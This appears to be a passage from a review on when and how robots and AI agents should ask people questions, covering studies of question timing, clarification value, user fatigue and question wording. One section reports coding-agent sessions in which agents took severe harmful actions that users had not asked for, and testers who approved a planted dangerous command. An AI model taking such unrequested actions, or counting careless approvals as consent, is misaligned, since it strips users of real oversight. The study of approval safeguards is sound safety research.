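The studies so far used interruptions unrelated to the person's work. But many of a robot's questions concern what the person is doing, and asking them later may be worse for her too, because she has to remember what she did. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a household robot sees through its owner's smart glasses and asks about the things she handles. When she drinks from a cup, for example, the system lists facts about it that could change how the robot helps her later, such as whose cup it is. It scores each fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to what she is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness, and multiplies the scores. It then asks about the fact with the highest product, or stays silent if every product is zero.

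Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tested three ways of teaching the robot in a laboratory furnished like a home. In each of three rounds, they took five everyday objects out of a box and put them away. In one round, the robot asked nothing, and they told it whatever they thought it should know. In another, they finished tidying, moved away from the table and answered the robot's questions in a batch. In the third, the robot asked its questions while they tidied. In both rounds with questions, it could ask at most three per object. Participants then rated the burden of each round from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a greater burden.

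| Measure | User-led teaching | Questions after the task | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Ranked first, out of 18 people | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not reliably differ between the three rounds. People found the robot easier to teach when it asked questions, regardless of when it asked. They also had less to recall when it asked during the task, though this result comes from a single questionnaire item. The evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more is weak, since interruption did not reliably differ across the three rounds and the direct comparison with questions after the task was barely significant.

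The interviews may explain why 11 people still ranked questions during the task first. One found it easier to answer while holding the object and accepted pauses of a few seconds to avoid having to remember. Another preferred a few interruptions to worrying afterwards about what the robot had not learned. One person who preferred to wait wanted to answer in a comfortable place and thought that was worth the effort of recalling. When questions came after the task, one participant walked back to the table to look at an object before answering.

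The conditions favoured asking at once. Putting away five objects is light work, participants could go at their own pace, and they knew that the purpose of the session was to teach the robot. People also answered the delayed questions in a batch and away from the table, so the study cannot show how much of the recall burden came from the delay. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it is unclear whether sparing people's memory helps the robot. Still, the finding suggests a narrower rule, that a robot should ask about mugs while its owner is putting one away and not an hour later.

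The system sometimes took too long to produce a question. One participant had moved on to other objects while it was still asking about the first. Hu and colleagues recommend checking again, just before asking, whether a question still fits what the person is doing, and then asking, postponing or dropping it. If the robot postpones a question, it can save a picture of the moment, with the owner's permission, to show her later.

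### What the task loses by waiting

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a missing detail is worth to an AI agent at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks from which earlier researchers had removed a necessary detail. The detail could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or background context. The agent could not ask for it. In some runs, a message that appeared to come from the user supplied the detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions, based on how many the same model took when given the full request from the start. In other runs, the detail never came.

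The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm). Gulati and colleagues ran each model three times on each task in each condition. The table gives the chance that at least one of the three runs succeeded. It omits context because too few tasks tested it.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Known from the start | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
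|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
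| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The clearest result is in the first row. On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a job did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. By 70%, learning it no longer helped. These jobs take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, a user asks for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, three models all chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, when the user wanted CSV, a simple table format. If the correction came at 50%, two of them had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

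Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound on the value of information:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here VOI(t) is what the answer is worth at time t, VOI(0) is its worth at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. A missing goal affects almost every action, so C rises quickly. They expected missing inputs to lose value more slowly, because an agent can sometimes find the data by looking around. They conclude that an input is worth asking about until roughly halfway.

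The figures support this only loosely. On MCP-Atlas the input row falls less steeply than the goal row, but the gain from learning the input was smaller to begin with. Learning the input at 10% raised the success rate from 0.33 to 0.46, and learning it at 30% or 50% raised it only to 0.36. On SWE-Bench Pro the inputs lost value faster than the goals did. An agent that learned the goal of a repair at 70% still had a success rate of 0.81, compared with 0.46 for one that never learned the goal. A programmer who has read the code and found the fault can probably use much of that work whatever the exact request turns out to be.

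The abstract makes the stronger claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint makes an agent do worse than if it had never asked. The table doesn't support this. The strongest evidence for the claim is a missing input on MCP-Atlas, where clarification at 90% scored 0.25 against 0.33 for never asking, a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. For missing goals on the same benchmark, the scores were 0.39 and 0.40, which are effectively the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers of all three kinds beat never asking by 0.12 or more. Later in the paper, Gulati and colleagues write that earlier clarification is better but that there is no sharp point after which it becomes useless.

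A late answer can sometimes do harm. In one office task, the agent learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands. Agents that went back to rescale their figures sometimes introduced errors and scored worse than agents that never received the rule. This is a reason to handle late corrections carefully, but the averages give no general reason to stop asking after the midpoint.

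Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models chose to ask questions. They gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each on 100 sessions of TheAgentCompany tasks with a detail missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These rates are not fully spontaneous, because the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool to ask for it. This makes it more striking that Gemini never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd given that instruction and the missing detail in every session.

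The paper concludes that no model asked at the best time. That may be right, but the evidence for the best time to ask about a missing goal comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. Gulati and colleagues, however, observed when the models asked on TheAgentCompany, where even an early answer about the goal made no difference. The models date from late 2025, and later ones may ask at different times.

### Now, at the next breakpoint, or at the end

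The start of a task is usually a good time to ask, for both the person and the task. Someone who has just made a request has not yet turned to anything else, and learning a missing goal helps the agent most at that point. An assistant should therefore check the goal before it starts work. It shouldn't ask everything then, because an agent may find some details by itself once it looks around, as Gulati and colleagues point out. The person's interests and the task's conflict when questions come up later, and a designer can use the following steps for those questions.

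1. Find the first action that depends on the answer. This is the deadline for the question. For the mug robot it is putting away the first mug, and for an agent writing a quarterly report it may be the first search for data.
2. Push the deadline back by doing other work first. The robot can stack the plates. If the answer will take a while to arrive, the assistant should announce the question early without demanding an answer, since, as Wang and colleagues showed, the person can then reply while the work goes on.
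3. Estimate what a wrong guess would cost after the deadline. Moving one mug costs little, so the robot can put it in cupboard A and carry on. Sending an email or deleting a file may be impossible to undo, so the assistant has to stop there if it has no answer.
4. Watch for a breakpoint before the deadline. The end of a piece of work is better than a pause inside it, and closing a window is better than opening one. If the question concerns something the person is handling, ask while she still has it in front of her, provided that she isn't in a hurry.
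5. If the deadline arrives without a breakpoint, compare the cost of a wrong guess or an idle assistant with the extra cost of interrupting now.
6. Just before asking, check that the question still matters and still fits what the person is doing. If it doesn't, postpone it or drop it.

The robot doesn't need answers to teaching questions during the current task, so it can hold them until the owner has finished for the evening. The exception is a question that depends on details she will forget, such as why she put a particular bowl on the top shelf.

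The fifth step is easy for the mug question. Asking in mid-sentence takes about 4 seconds more of the owner's time than asking after the letter, and annoys her about 4 points more on Bailey and Konstan's 25-point scale. A robot with nothing else to do loses only its own time by waiting, so it should wait unless she is about to leave the house or needs the dishwasher. The report agent should ask at once if it discovers at its second action that "quarter" could mean a fiscal or a calendar quarter. Thirty actions on the wrong table would delay the report, and the person who asked for it would have to notice the mistake, explain it and wait again, which would take her far more than 4 seconds.

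When asking now and waiting would do about equal harm, negotiated interruption is a reasonable default. The assistant shows that it has a question and roughly how long it can wait, which only it knows. The person chooses when to hear the question, because she knows better than any model of her task whether an interruption would make her forget a sentence she has in mind. This works less well when several agents are waiting for the same person, because they have to share the same few breakpoints in her work.

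## How many questions people tolerate, and when their answers get worse

A robot that waits for good moments can still ask too many questions. Its owner may become annoyed and stop replying, like an office worker who learns to walk past a robot that keeps asking for help. The robot can detect this. It is much harder to detect when she keeps replying but has stopped thinking about the questions, because a careless answer sounds the same as a considered one. A designer who checks only whether people still answer will miss this, and the robot will keep acting on answers that may be no better than its own guesses.

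### A robot that asks after every example

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise figures made of two paper cutouts. A "house", for example, was any figure with a pink triangle above a square. The teacher laid out two cutouts and either told the robot whether they made a house or tested it by asking whether they did. The robot's questions were requests for a particular example, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" The experimenter told the teachers they could ignore these requests.

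Each person taught the robot four times, under four different rules:

- The robot never asked.
- The robot asked after every example.
- The robot asked only if the teacher's examples had stopped teaching it anything new, or if few of the possible examples still could.
- The robot asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

The figures below come from Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same experiment in more detail.

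| Measure | Never asked | Asked every time | Asked under set conditions | Asked when invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who taught the figure exactly, out of 24 | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Questions per session | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| Minutes per session | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Who was in control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
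| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |

Cakmak and colleagues found that the robot learned far better when it could ask questions, with no reliable difference between the three rules that allowed them. About three questions per session therefore helped nearly as much as six or seven. Questions also gave teachers a better idea of what the robot knew. Without questions, teachers thought the robot was about 88% accurate when it was 78% accurate, so many stopped too early. With questions, they underestimated its accuracy by 4 to 6 points and kept teaching after it had finished learning, which is probably why questions did not reliably shorten the sessions.

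People wanted the robot to ask questions, but they also wanted to decide when. Teachers felt significantly less in control when the robot asked every time than under any other rule. At the end, each teacher had to choose between the robot that asked under set conditions and the one that waited for an invitation. Two-thirds chose the one that waited. The others said that set conditions took less effort and felt more balanced. Cakmak and colleagues left the robot that asked every time out of this choice, so the result doesn't show how many teachers would have preferred it.

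One teacher called the constant questions annoying and another felt "unnecessary". Some liked them because they made teaching easy, including one who said "I didn't have to think", while another complained that they "turned my brain off". Both of these teachers were describing thinking less, which is a concern for a robot that relies on its teacher's judgment, even when the teacher is happy. It did no visible harm in this experiment, where all 24 robots that asked constantly learned their figure exactly, but the teachers could get the right answers from a definition on a whiteboard.

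Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when the robot, Simon, asked fewer, but they found the opposite. Part of the reason is that Simon could request only one new cutout at a time, so it sometimes asked a question it already knew the answer to in order to reach a better one. These questions made up about 26% of the total when Simon asked only under set conditions, but only 7% when it asked every time. Teachers seldom answered them under either rule. Of the questions that could teach Simon something, teachers answered about 87% under set conditions and 84% when it asked every time. Whether people replied therefore depended much more on whether the question was worth answering than on how many questions had come before it. Cakmak and colleagues advise against asking questions that teach the robot nothing, since these can make people doubt that the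 others are worth answering.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to tolerance. Everyone taught the silent robot first, and each rule was always paired with the same figure, even though many teachers found some figures harder than others. The sessions lasted about six minutes and teaching was the only task, so the questions interrupted nothing, even at more than one a minute. An owner writing a letter would probably reach her limit much sooner. A high reply rate can also hide reluctance. In an earlier experiment with Simon that Cakmak describes, one teacher wanted to "disobey" the robot's requests but sometimes "gave in" out of "pity".

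### One dangerous command among routine ones

The clearest evidence of people replying without thinking comes from coding agents. Anthropic reported a study of approval prompts in August 2026, in the same announcement as the 97% approval rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

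Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were still replying, so a designer looking only at reply rates would have missed the problem. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces the prompts by checking each action, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. For this comparison, the company doesn't say how often the classifier also blocked harmless commands.

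The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers as well as fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. More importantly, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue from that session can't explain most of those approvals, so a shorter session would not have made these testers careful.

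The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment could do any damage. Developers with their own files at stake might read more closely, or less closely if they have approved similar commands every day for months. In real work, among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. That comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and people who keep manual approval may do different work. An AI model also graded the harm. Anthropic published all of these figures to justify a change to its product, so independent researchers should repeat the study before anyone treats 13.6% as a general rate of attention.

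Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, attributes this to users accepting the risk rather than facing hundreds of prompts per session. These users have run out of patience, and the agent can no longer use the prompts to ask them anything important.

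*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them were probably watching the agent work instead of answering its questions.

### Why people give a good-enough answer

Survey researchers call answering without much thought "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. In his account, answering carefully means understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and turning the judgment into a reply. People who are satisficing may do all four less thoroughly and settle for the first acceptable answer. In the stronger form, they skip memory and judgment and give a reply that merely looks reasonable.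 They may agree with whatever the question proposes, favour leaving things as they are, give every item the same rating, say "don't know", or choose at random.

Krosnick argued that people are more likely to satisfice when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it, and when they are less motivated. Motivation tends to fall as a questionnaire goes on, which is why the number of questions matters. But a hard question about something the owner doesn't care about can get a careless answer even if it is the only question that evening.

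An approval prompt makes satisficing easy. The user can agree with one keystroke and let the work continue, but to refuse, they have to decide what should happen instead. An owner asked "Shall I put the mugs in A?" can likewise end the conversation by saying yes, but has to think of another place if they say no.

Careless approval can be sensible. If a prompt takes ten seconds to read properly, a user who approves the usual 97% spends nearly 17 minutes reading 100 prompts to find about three that she would refuse, and most of those three may be harmless. She can't tell in advance which prompts are worth reading. An assistant that asks about many safe actions therefore gives her less reason to read any of its questions, including one about deleting her files.

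Satisficing could explain the decline in Anthropic's study, but the study did not test for it. Some testers may have read the command but been unable to recognize the danger, which rest would not fix. Others may have trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work rather than growing trust. An assistant that treats 50 quick approvals as permission to do more could therefore be relying on answers people gave without thinking.

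### A few large questions or many small ones

Claude Code can also propose a whole plan for the user to approve before it starts. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. This suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

The gap has other possible causes, though. People may reject a plan because they prefer another order of work, such as building a different feature first. The plans may also be wrong more often than the single commands. Neither explanation involves attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points to another difference. Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user little to judge by, whereas a plan describes what the agent intends to do. Plans therefore explain more than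 prompts and also appear less often, and the 39% isn't enough to tell which difference matters more.

A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people notice the most dangerous step in a plan, because Anthropic planted no dangerous steps in plans. Suppose the mug robot says that it will put the mugs in A, stack the plates on the left and throw out the chipped bowl. The owner may object to the plates and overlook the bowl, which was her grandmother's. She would be more likely to notice a separate question about the bowl, if the robot hadn't already asked her about every plate.

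A designer can therefore ask one large question about preferences, such as where things go, and a separate one about each action that can't be undone. This keeps the separate questions rare enough to stand out. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its classifier running.

One answer can also cover many actions if the person gives a rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study with 16 users, tested an interface that let them approve a limited class of actions, such as sending email only to addresses within their company. They granted these limited permissions 46% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts. Only three users said they normally read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. That click also sets a rule, but a much broader one than most of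 them would have chosen if they had thought about it.

### Signs that answers are getting worse

People who label data for AI systems or compare the systems' outputs answer hundreds of short questions, so their records are useful for studying the signs of careless answering and how often those signs mislead.

**Faster replies** are the easiest sign of worsening answers to measure, but the least reliable. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who judged whether 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, were positive, negative or neutral. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth of seven batches. Agreement between the students also fell, from 92 to 60 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. But speed rose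 most at the second batch, when agreement was still steady, and agreement fell most sharply at the fifth, when speed had levelled off. The students seem to have got faster mainly because they had learned the task.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare AI-written stories, and kept the answers of one who worked unusually fast. That person was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and removing their answers changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points. The small change is weak evidence that the person was careful, since removing one careless person in seven might also change little. The steady pace is better evidence. An assistant should likewise compare a person's reply times with their earlier ones on similar questions, and look for a sudden change.

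**Repeated defaults** are a better sign that answers are getting worse, if the assistant accounts for how often answers repeat by chance. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted how many times in a row each student gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two students, and the researchers interpreted this as labelling on autopilot. However, runs would average about 1.6 if the finished dataset's labels were in random order, so the later runs were only slightly longer than expected by chance.

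The pattern is easier to interpret when the default has nothing to do with the content. *SIPO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, randomly placed the two models' outputs on the left or right and excluded people who chose the same side almost every time. The mug robot can similarly alternate at random between "A or B?" and "B or A?". An owner who always picks the cupboard named first is probably not considering the question, while one who always picks A may just want her mugs there.

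Lower consistency on repeated questions means little unless we know how often people normally change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They had agreed to do the work and could take their time, so a mismatch in about a third of cases is normal for questions of taste. Slight preferences were much less stable than strong ones, and the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. If a robot's owner changes her mind about which way the mug handles should point, she may never have had a firm preference, but if she gives two different answers about which medicine she takes in the morning, the robot should stop and check.

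**Wrong answers to questions with known answers** are the most direct sign that answers are getting worse. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists such questions among the usual checks on people who label preferences, along with agreement between labellers. Anthropic's planted command was a question of this kind. At home, each one interrupts the owner again, and she may resent being tested if she finds out. Most questions about preferences have no known answer, and a single owner has no second labeller to compare with.

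People's answers don't always get worse as they answer more questions. Four of the seven people who judged stories reported no fatigue, and only one was sure that fatigue would have changed the answers, although tired people may not judge this well. The form of the question may matter too. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), the judgments of people who chose between two AI answers fell in quality more than twice as fast per hour as those of people who could also record how unsure they were. Each group had only five people, and the researchers were testing their own method.

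Answers can also get worse because of other demands on a person's time. Agreement among the Setswana labellers dropped most as assignment deadlines and tests arrived, and the students began to label the same tweets days or weeks apart. Tweets that all three labelled within a minute got almost perfect agreement, while tweets labelled more than a day apart scored 65 on the same scale. Since most of the quick, simultaneous work came early, the data can't separate the effect of a busy term from the effect of having labelled thousands of tweets. Similarly, a robot that gets worse answers in its owner's busiest week can't tell whether the cause is her workload or the number of questions she has already answered. Asking fewer questions that week would help in either case, while a fixed cap on questions wouldn't adjust to her deadlines.

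An assistant can often check an answer by watching what the person does next. If the owner says the mugs go in cabinet A and moves them to cabinet B the next day, she either changed her mind or wasn't listening to the question. One such correction proves little, but several in a month would justify trusting her quick replies less and saving the remaining questions for things she cares about. This check comes too late for irreversible actions. If she carelessly approves throwing out a bowl, the robot learns of the mistake only after the bowl is gone.

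## Choosing the form and wording of a question

Krosnick argues that people are more likely to answer hard questions carelessly, and a designer can control a question's difficulty more easily than the owner's mood. The mug robot can ask her about the same uncertainty with a yes-or-no question, a choice between two cupboards, or a request to come over and show it. These forms interrupt her letter for different lengths of time, and some replies give the robot much more information than others.

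For a long time, researchers who built learning programs ignored these differences. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014), a survey of programs that choose their own training data, describes how the field treated whoever answered as an "oracle" with no bias or inconsistency. The wording of a question makes no difference to an oracle. Some tests still share part of this assumption. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a scripted stand-in for a person deliberately gets some answers wrong, but its replies don't depend on the question's wording. Such a test can show whether asking is worthwhile, but it can't help a designer choose between two wordings.

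### One fact in five forms

Suppose a robot's owner keeps white mugs in cupboard A and coloured mugs in cupboard B. The robot is holding a blue mug and hasn't worked out her rule.

| Form | The robot's question | What the answer gives it | What it asks of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Puts the mug in A: "Is this right?" | A yes or no about one mug | A look and one word |
| Demonstration | Holds out the mug: "Can you show me where this goes?" | The right place for one mug | Getting up and doing the job |
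| Feature | "Does the colour matter?" | Whether colour matters, for every mug | Thinking about a rule she may never have put into words |
| Comparison | "Cupboard A or cupboard B?" | The better of two places for one mug | Weighing two options |
| Open question | "How do you sort the mugs?" | Possibly the whole rule | Composing an answer |

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) defines the first three forms for robots that learn skills from people's demonstrations. In a label query, the robot carries out an action and asks whether it was correct. A "yes" gives the robot another good example, but a "no" is harder to use because it applies to the whole motion even if only the last part was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot stop after each step and ask about that step alone.

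In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a starting situation and the person demonstrates the task from there, so the robot has less control over what it learns than in a label query. People may also demonstrate something different from what they want. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out that people struggle to guide a robot arm with many joints, and that they prefer self-driving cars to take fewer risks than they do when driving themselves.

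A feature query asks about a property of the task, so one answer can cover mugs that the robot has never seen. Cakmak and Thomaz took the idea from programs that sort documents, where the teacher says whether a particular word is a strong sign of a category. This takes far less time than reading and labelling emails one by one. Feature queries work only if the features mean something to people, as words and colours do.

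Comparisons spare the person from composing an answer, but they show only which option she prefers. If a robot offers two cupboards and both are wrong, a reply of "B" looks like approval. Comparisons also become tiring as the number of options grows. *Improving Parsing and Perception through Human-Robot Dialog* gives scrolling through a long list of options as an example of tedious feedback, and presents a robot assistant that asks for less feedback as it learns.

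An open question is the only one of the five likely to turn up an exception, such as a mug with no handle that lives on the windowsill, but the robot may not understand the reply. Brown CS (2017), the blog of Brown University's computer science department, describes trials in which a robot that chose its questions well was faster and more accurate than in two comparison conditions. The robot understood only the names of objects, yet participants believed it could understand phrases such as "on the left". People who overestimate a robot in this way will give it answers it can't use, and an open question doesn't prevent this.

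### What people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz expected that people would find it easy to answer the kinds of questions that people ask, so they studied 12 people learning four tasks. Two tasks involved reaching a goal, such as stacking coloured circles in the right order to make a pretend sandwich. The other two involved movements, such as shaking a block like a salt shaker over a bin. Participants watched videos of two demonstrations, asked at least three questions, and then did the task with the objects in a new arrangement.

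The learners each asked about 41 questions in sessions of about 25 minutes, or roughly one every 37 seconds. In the earlier experiment, Simon annoyed a teacher by asking less often, about once every 50 seconds. The comparison is loose because the learners were told to ask questions and an experimenter answered them. Still, it suggests that the rate alone doesn't explain the annoyance.

Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Among the feature queries, 35% tested whether something had to be a certain way ("it has to be green?"), 28% whether it mattered, and 27% whether an alternative would do ("Can I use other colors?"). Another 10% asked for a value outright, as in "How far do I lower it?" People usually proposed an answer and asked the teacher to confirm or correct it, and 81% of all their questions were yes-or-no questions.

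The share of demonstration queries is probably lower than it would be in a kitchen. Participants could replay the videos, so they had little reason to ask to see the task again. Cakmak and Thomaz also told them that the study would serve as a model for robots' questions, which may have made them ask in a more orderly way than usual.

In 62% of their questions, participants used the objects in front of them as well as words. For example, one person held a block in several different ways while asking whether the grip mattered. This was more common in questions about movements (74%) than in questions about goals (46%), presumably because movements are harder to describe.

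### How teachers rated the robot's questions

In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, they invited questions and Simon asked two. It asked only label queries about the cereal, demonstration queries about the salad and feature queries about the drink. For the drink, Simon tilted the bottle to different angles and asked, "Should I keep this orientation at the start?"

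| Measure | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
| Seconds in total | 17.4 | 31.4 | 16.7 |
| Ranked smartest, out of 18 people | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked least smart | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Ranked hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically reliable. The label query ranked easiest, but the differences could be due to chance. Feature queries took longer to answer than label queries, mainly because some people didn't understand them and the experimenter had to step in. Without those cases, the average time to answer a feature query falls from 7.2 to 4.1 seconds. Everyone who needed help was a non-native English speaker, which suggests that feature queries depend more on wording than label queries do.

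Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots mainly ask feature queries, with label queries as a good alternative that is easier to produce, but the evidence for this is thin. Each form was always paired with the same skill, so the skill may have affected the ratings. The thirteen votes for the smartest question reflect the impression the robot, Simon, made. The experiment didn't measure how much Simon learned from each form, because its questions were scripted and not based on a particular learning method. Teachers also disagreed about which form told the robot most, partly because they understood "informative" differently.

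Yes-or-no questions also lost information. Most people answered with a plain yes or no (17 of 18 for the label queries and 15 for the feature queries), even when they knew the answer was incomplete. One wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal." Another couldn't give a yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Some doubted that Simon would understand anything longer, so a robot that can understand answers like "sometimes" should tell people that it can.

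When an owner has a letter to write, how much of the time in the table she loses depends on the task. She has to watch all 14 seconds of a pouring motion to judge it, but for the mugs, the robot can put one in the cupboard without calling her and then ask her to glance at the result.

### Comparisons that a person can answer confidently

A comparison is useful only if the person can tell the options apart. Habibian and colleagues use a standard form of reward function to score each possible behaviour:

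R = θ · f

Here f lists things the robot can measure, such as how high it carries a plate, and θ is the weight she puts on each. If she wants plates carried low, her weight on height is negative. The robot doesn't know θ, so it shows her two behaviours and learns about θ from her choice.

If the two scores are close, she may pick either option. Researchers often model the probability that she picks the first option as 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)). If the scores differ by 3, she picks the option she prefers about 95% of the time. If they differ by 0.4, she does so about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

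The robot can take this into account before it asks, by scoring each candidate question:

gain(Q) = H(q | Q) − E_θ[H(q | Q, θ)]

Q is the question and q is the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which for a question with two possible answers runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (a fair coin toss). The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer it will hear. The second measures how unsure the owner herself would be, averaged over the preferences the robot thinks she might have. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of questions she would answer almost at random.

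Suppose the robot can ask the user either which way the mug handles should point or which cupboard the mugs go in. It thinks she is equally likely to prefer the handles pointing left or right, but she hardly cares, so her answer would match her slight preference only 60% of the time. For the cupboards, it has its usual estimate of a 70% chance that she wants A, and she would answer correctly 95% of the time.

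| Uncertainty, in bits | "Handles left or right?" | "Cupboard A or B?" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's, about the answer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The owner's own | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.62 |

A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would ask about the handles, but the full score is about 20 times higher for the cupboards. An easy question can still score low. She could answer "cupboard or dustbin?" without hesitation, but the robot already knows the answer, so the gain is close to zero. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a good question as one that divides the plausible goals into groups, so that any answer reduces the robot's uncertainty.

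The score, like the measure that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise, does not account for how much depends on the answer, so it is better for choosing between versions of a question than for deciding whether to ask at all. It also requires figures like 60% and 95%, which a designer can estimate by asking people to make the same comparison twice, some days apart.

### Several questions in a row

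One answer often isn't enough. If the owner says "bring me my mug" and there are eight on the shelf, the robot could point to each in turn and ask, "Is it this one?" If every mug is equally likely, it will need between one and seven questions, with an average of 4.4. Asking about properties can take fewer questions. If half the mugs are white, "Is it a white one?" leaves four, and two more questions that each halve the remaining set will always identify the mug.

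Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) automate this in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*. Their system uses a model that processes both images and text to list visual attributes of the objects, such as colour and shape. It calculates how much uncertainty a question about each attribute would remove, and favours attributes that people find easy to answer about. It then asks a question and repeats the process until one object is left. Terashima et al. argue that only maximising efficiency leads to wrong or hesitant answers, which then require more questions. For example, a maker's stamp on the base might divide the eight mugs as evenly as colour does, but few people know which stamp their favourite mug has.

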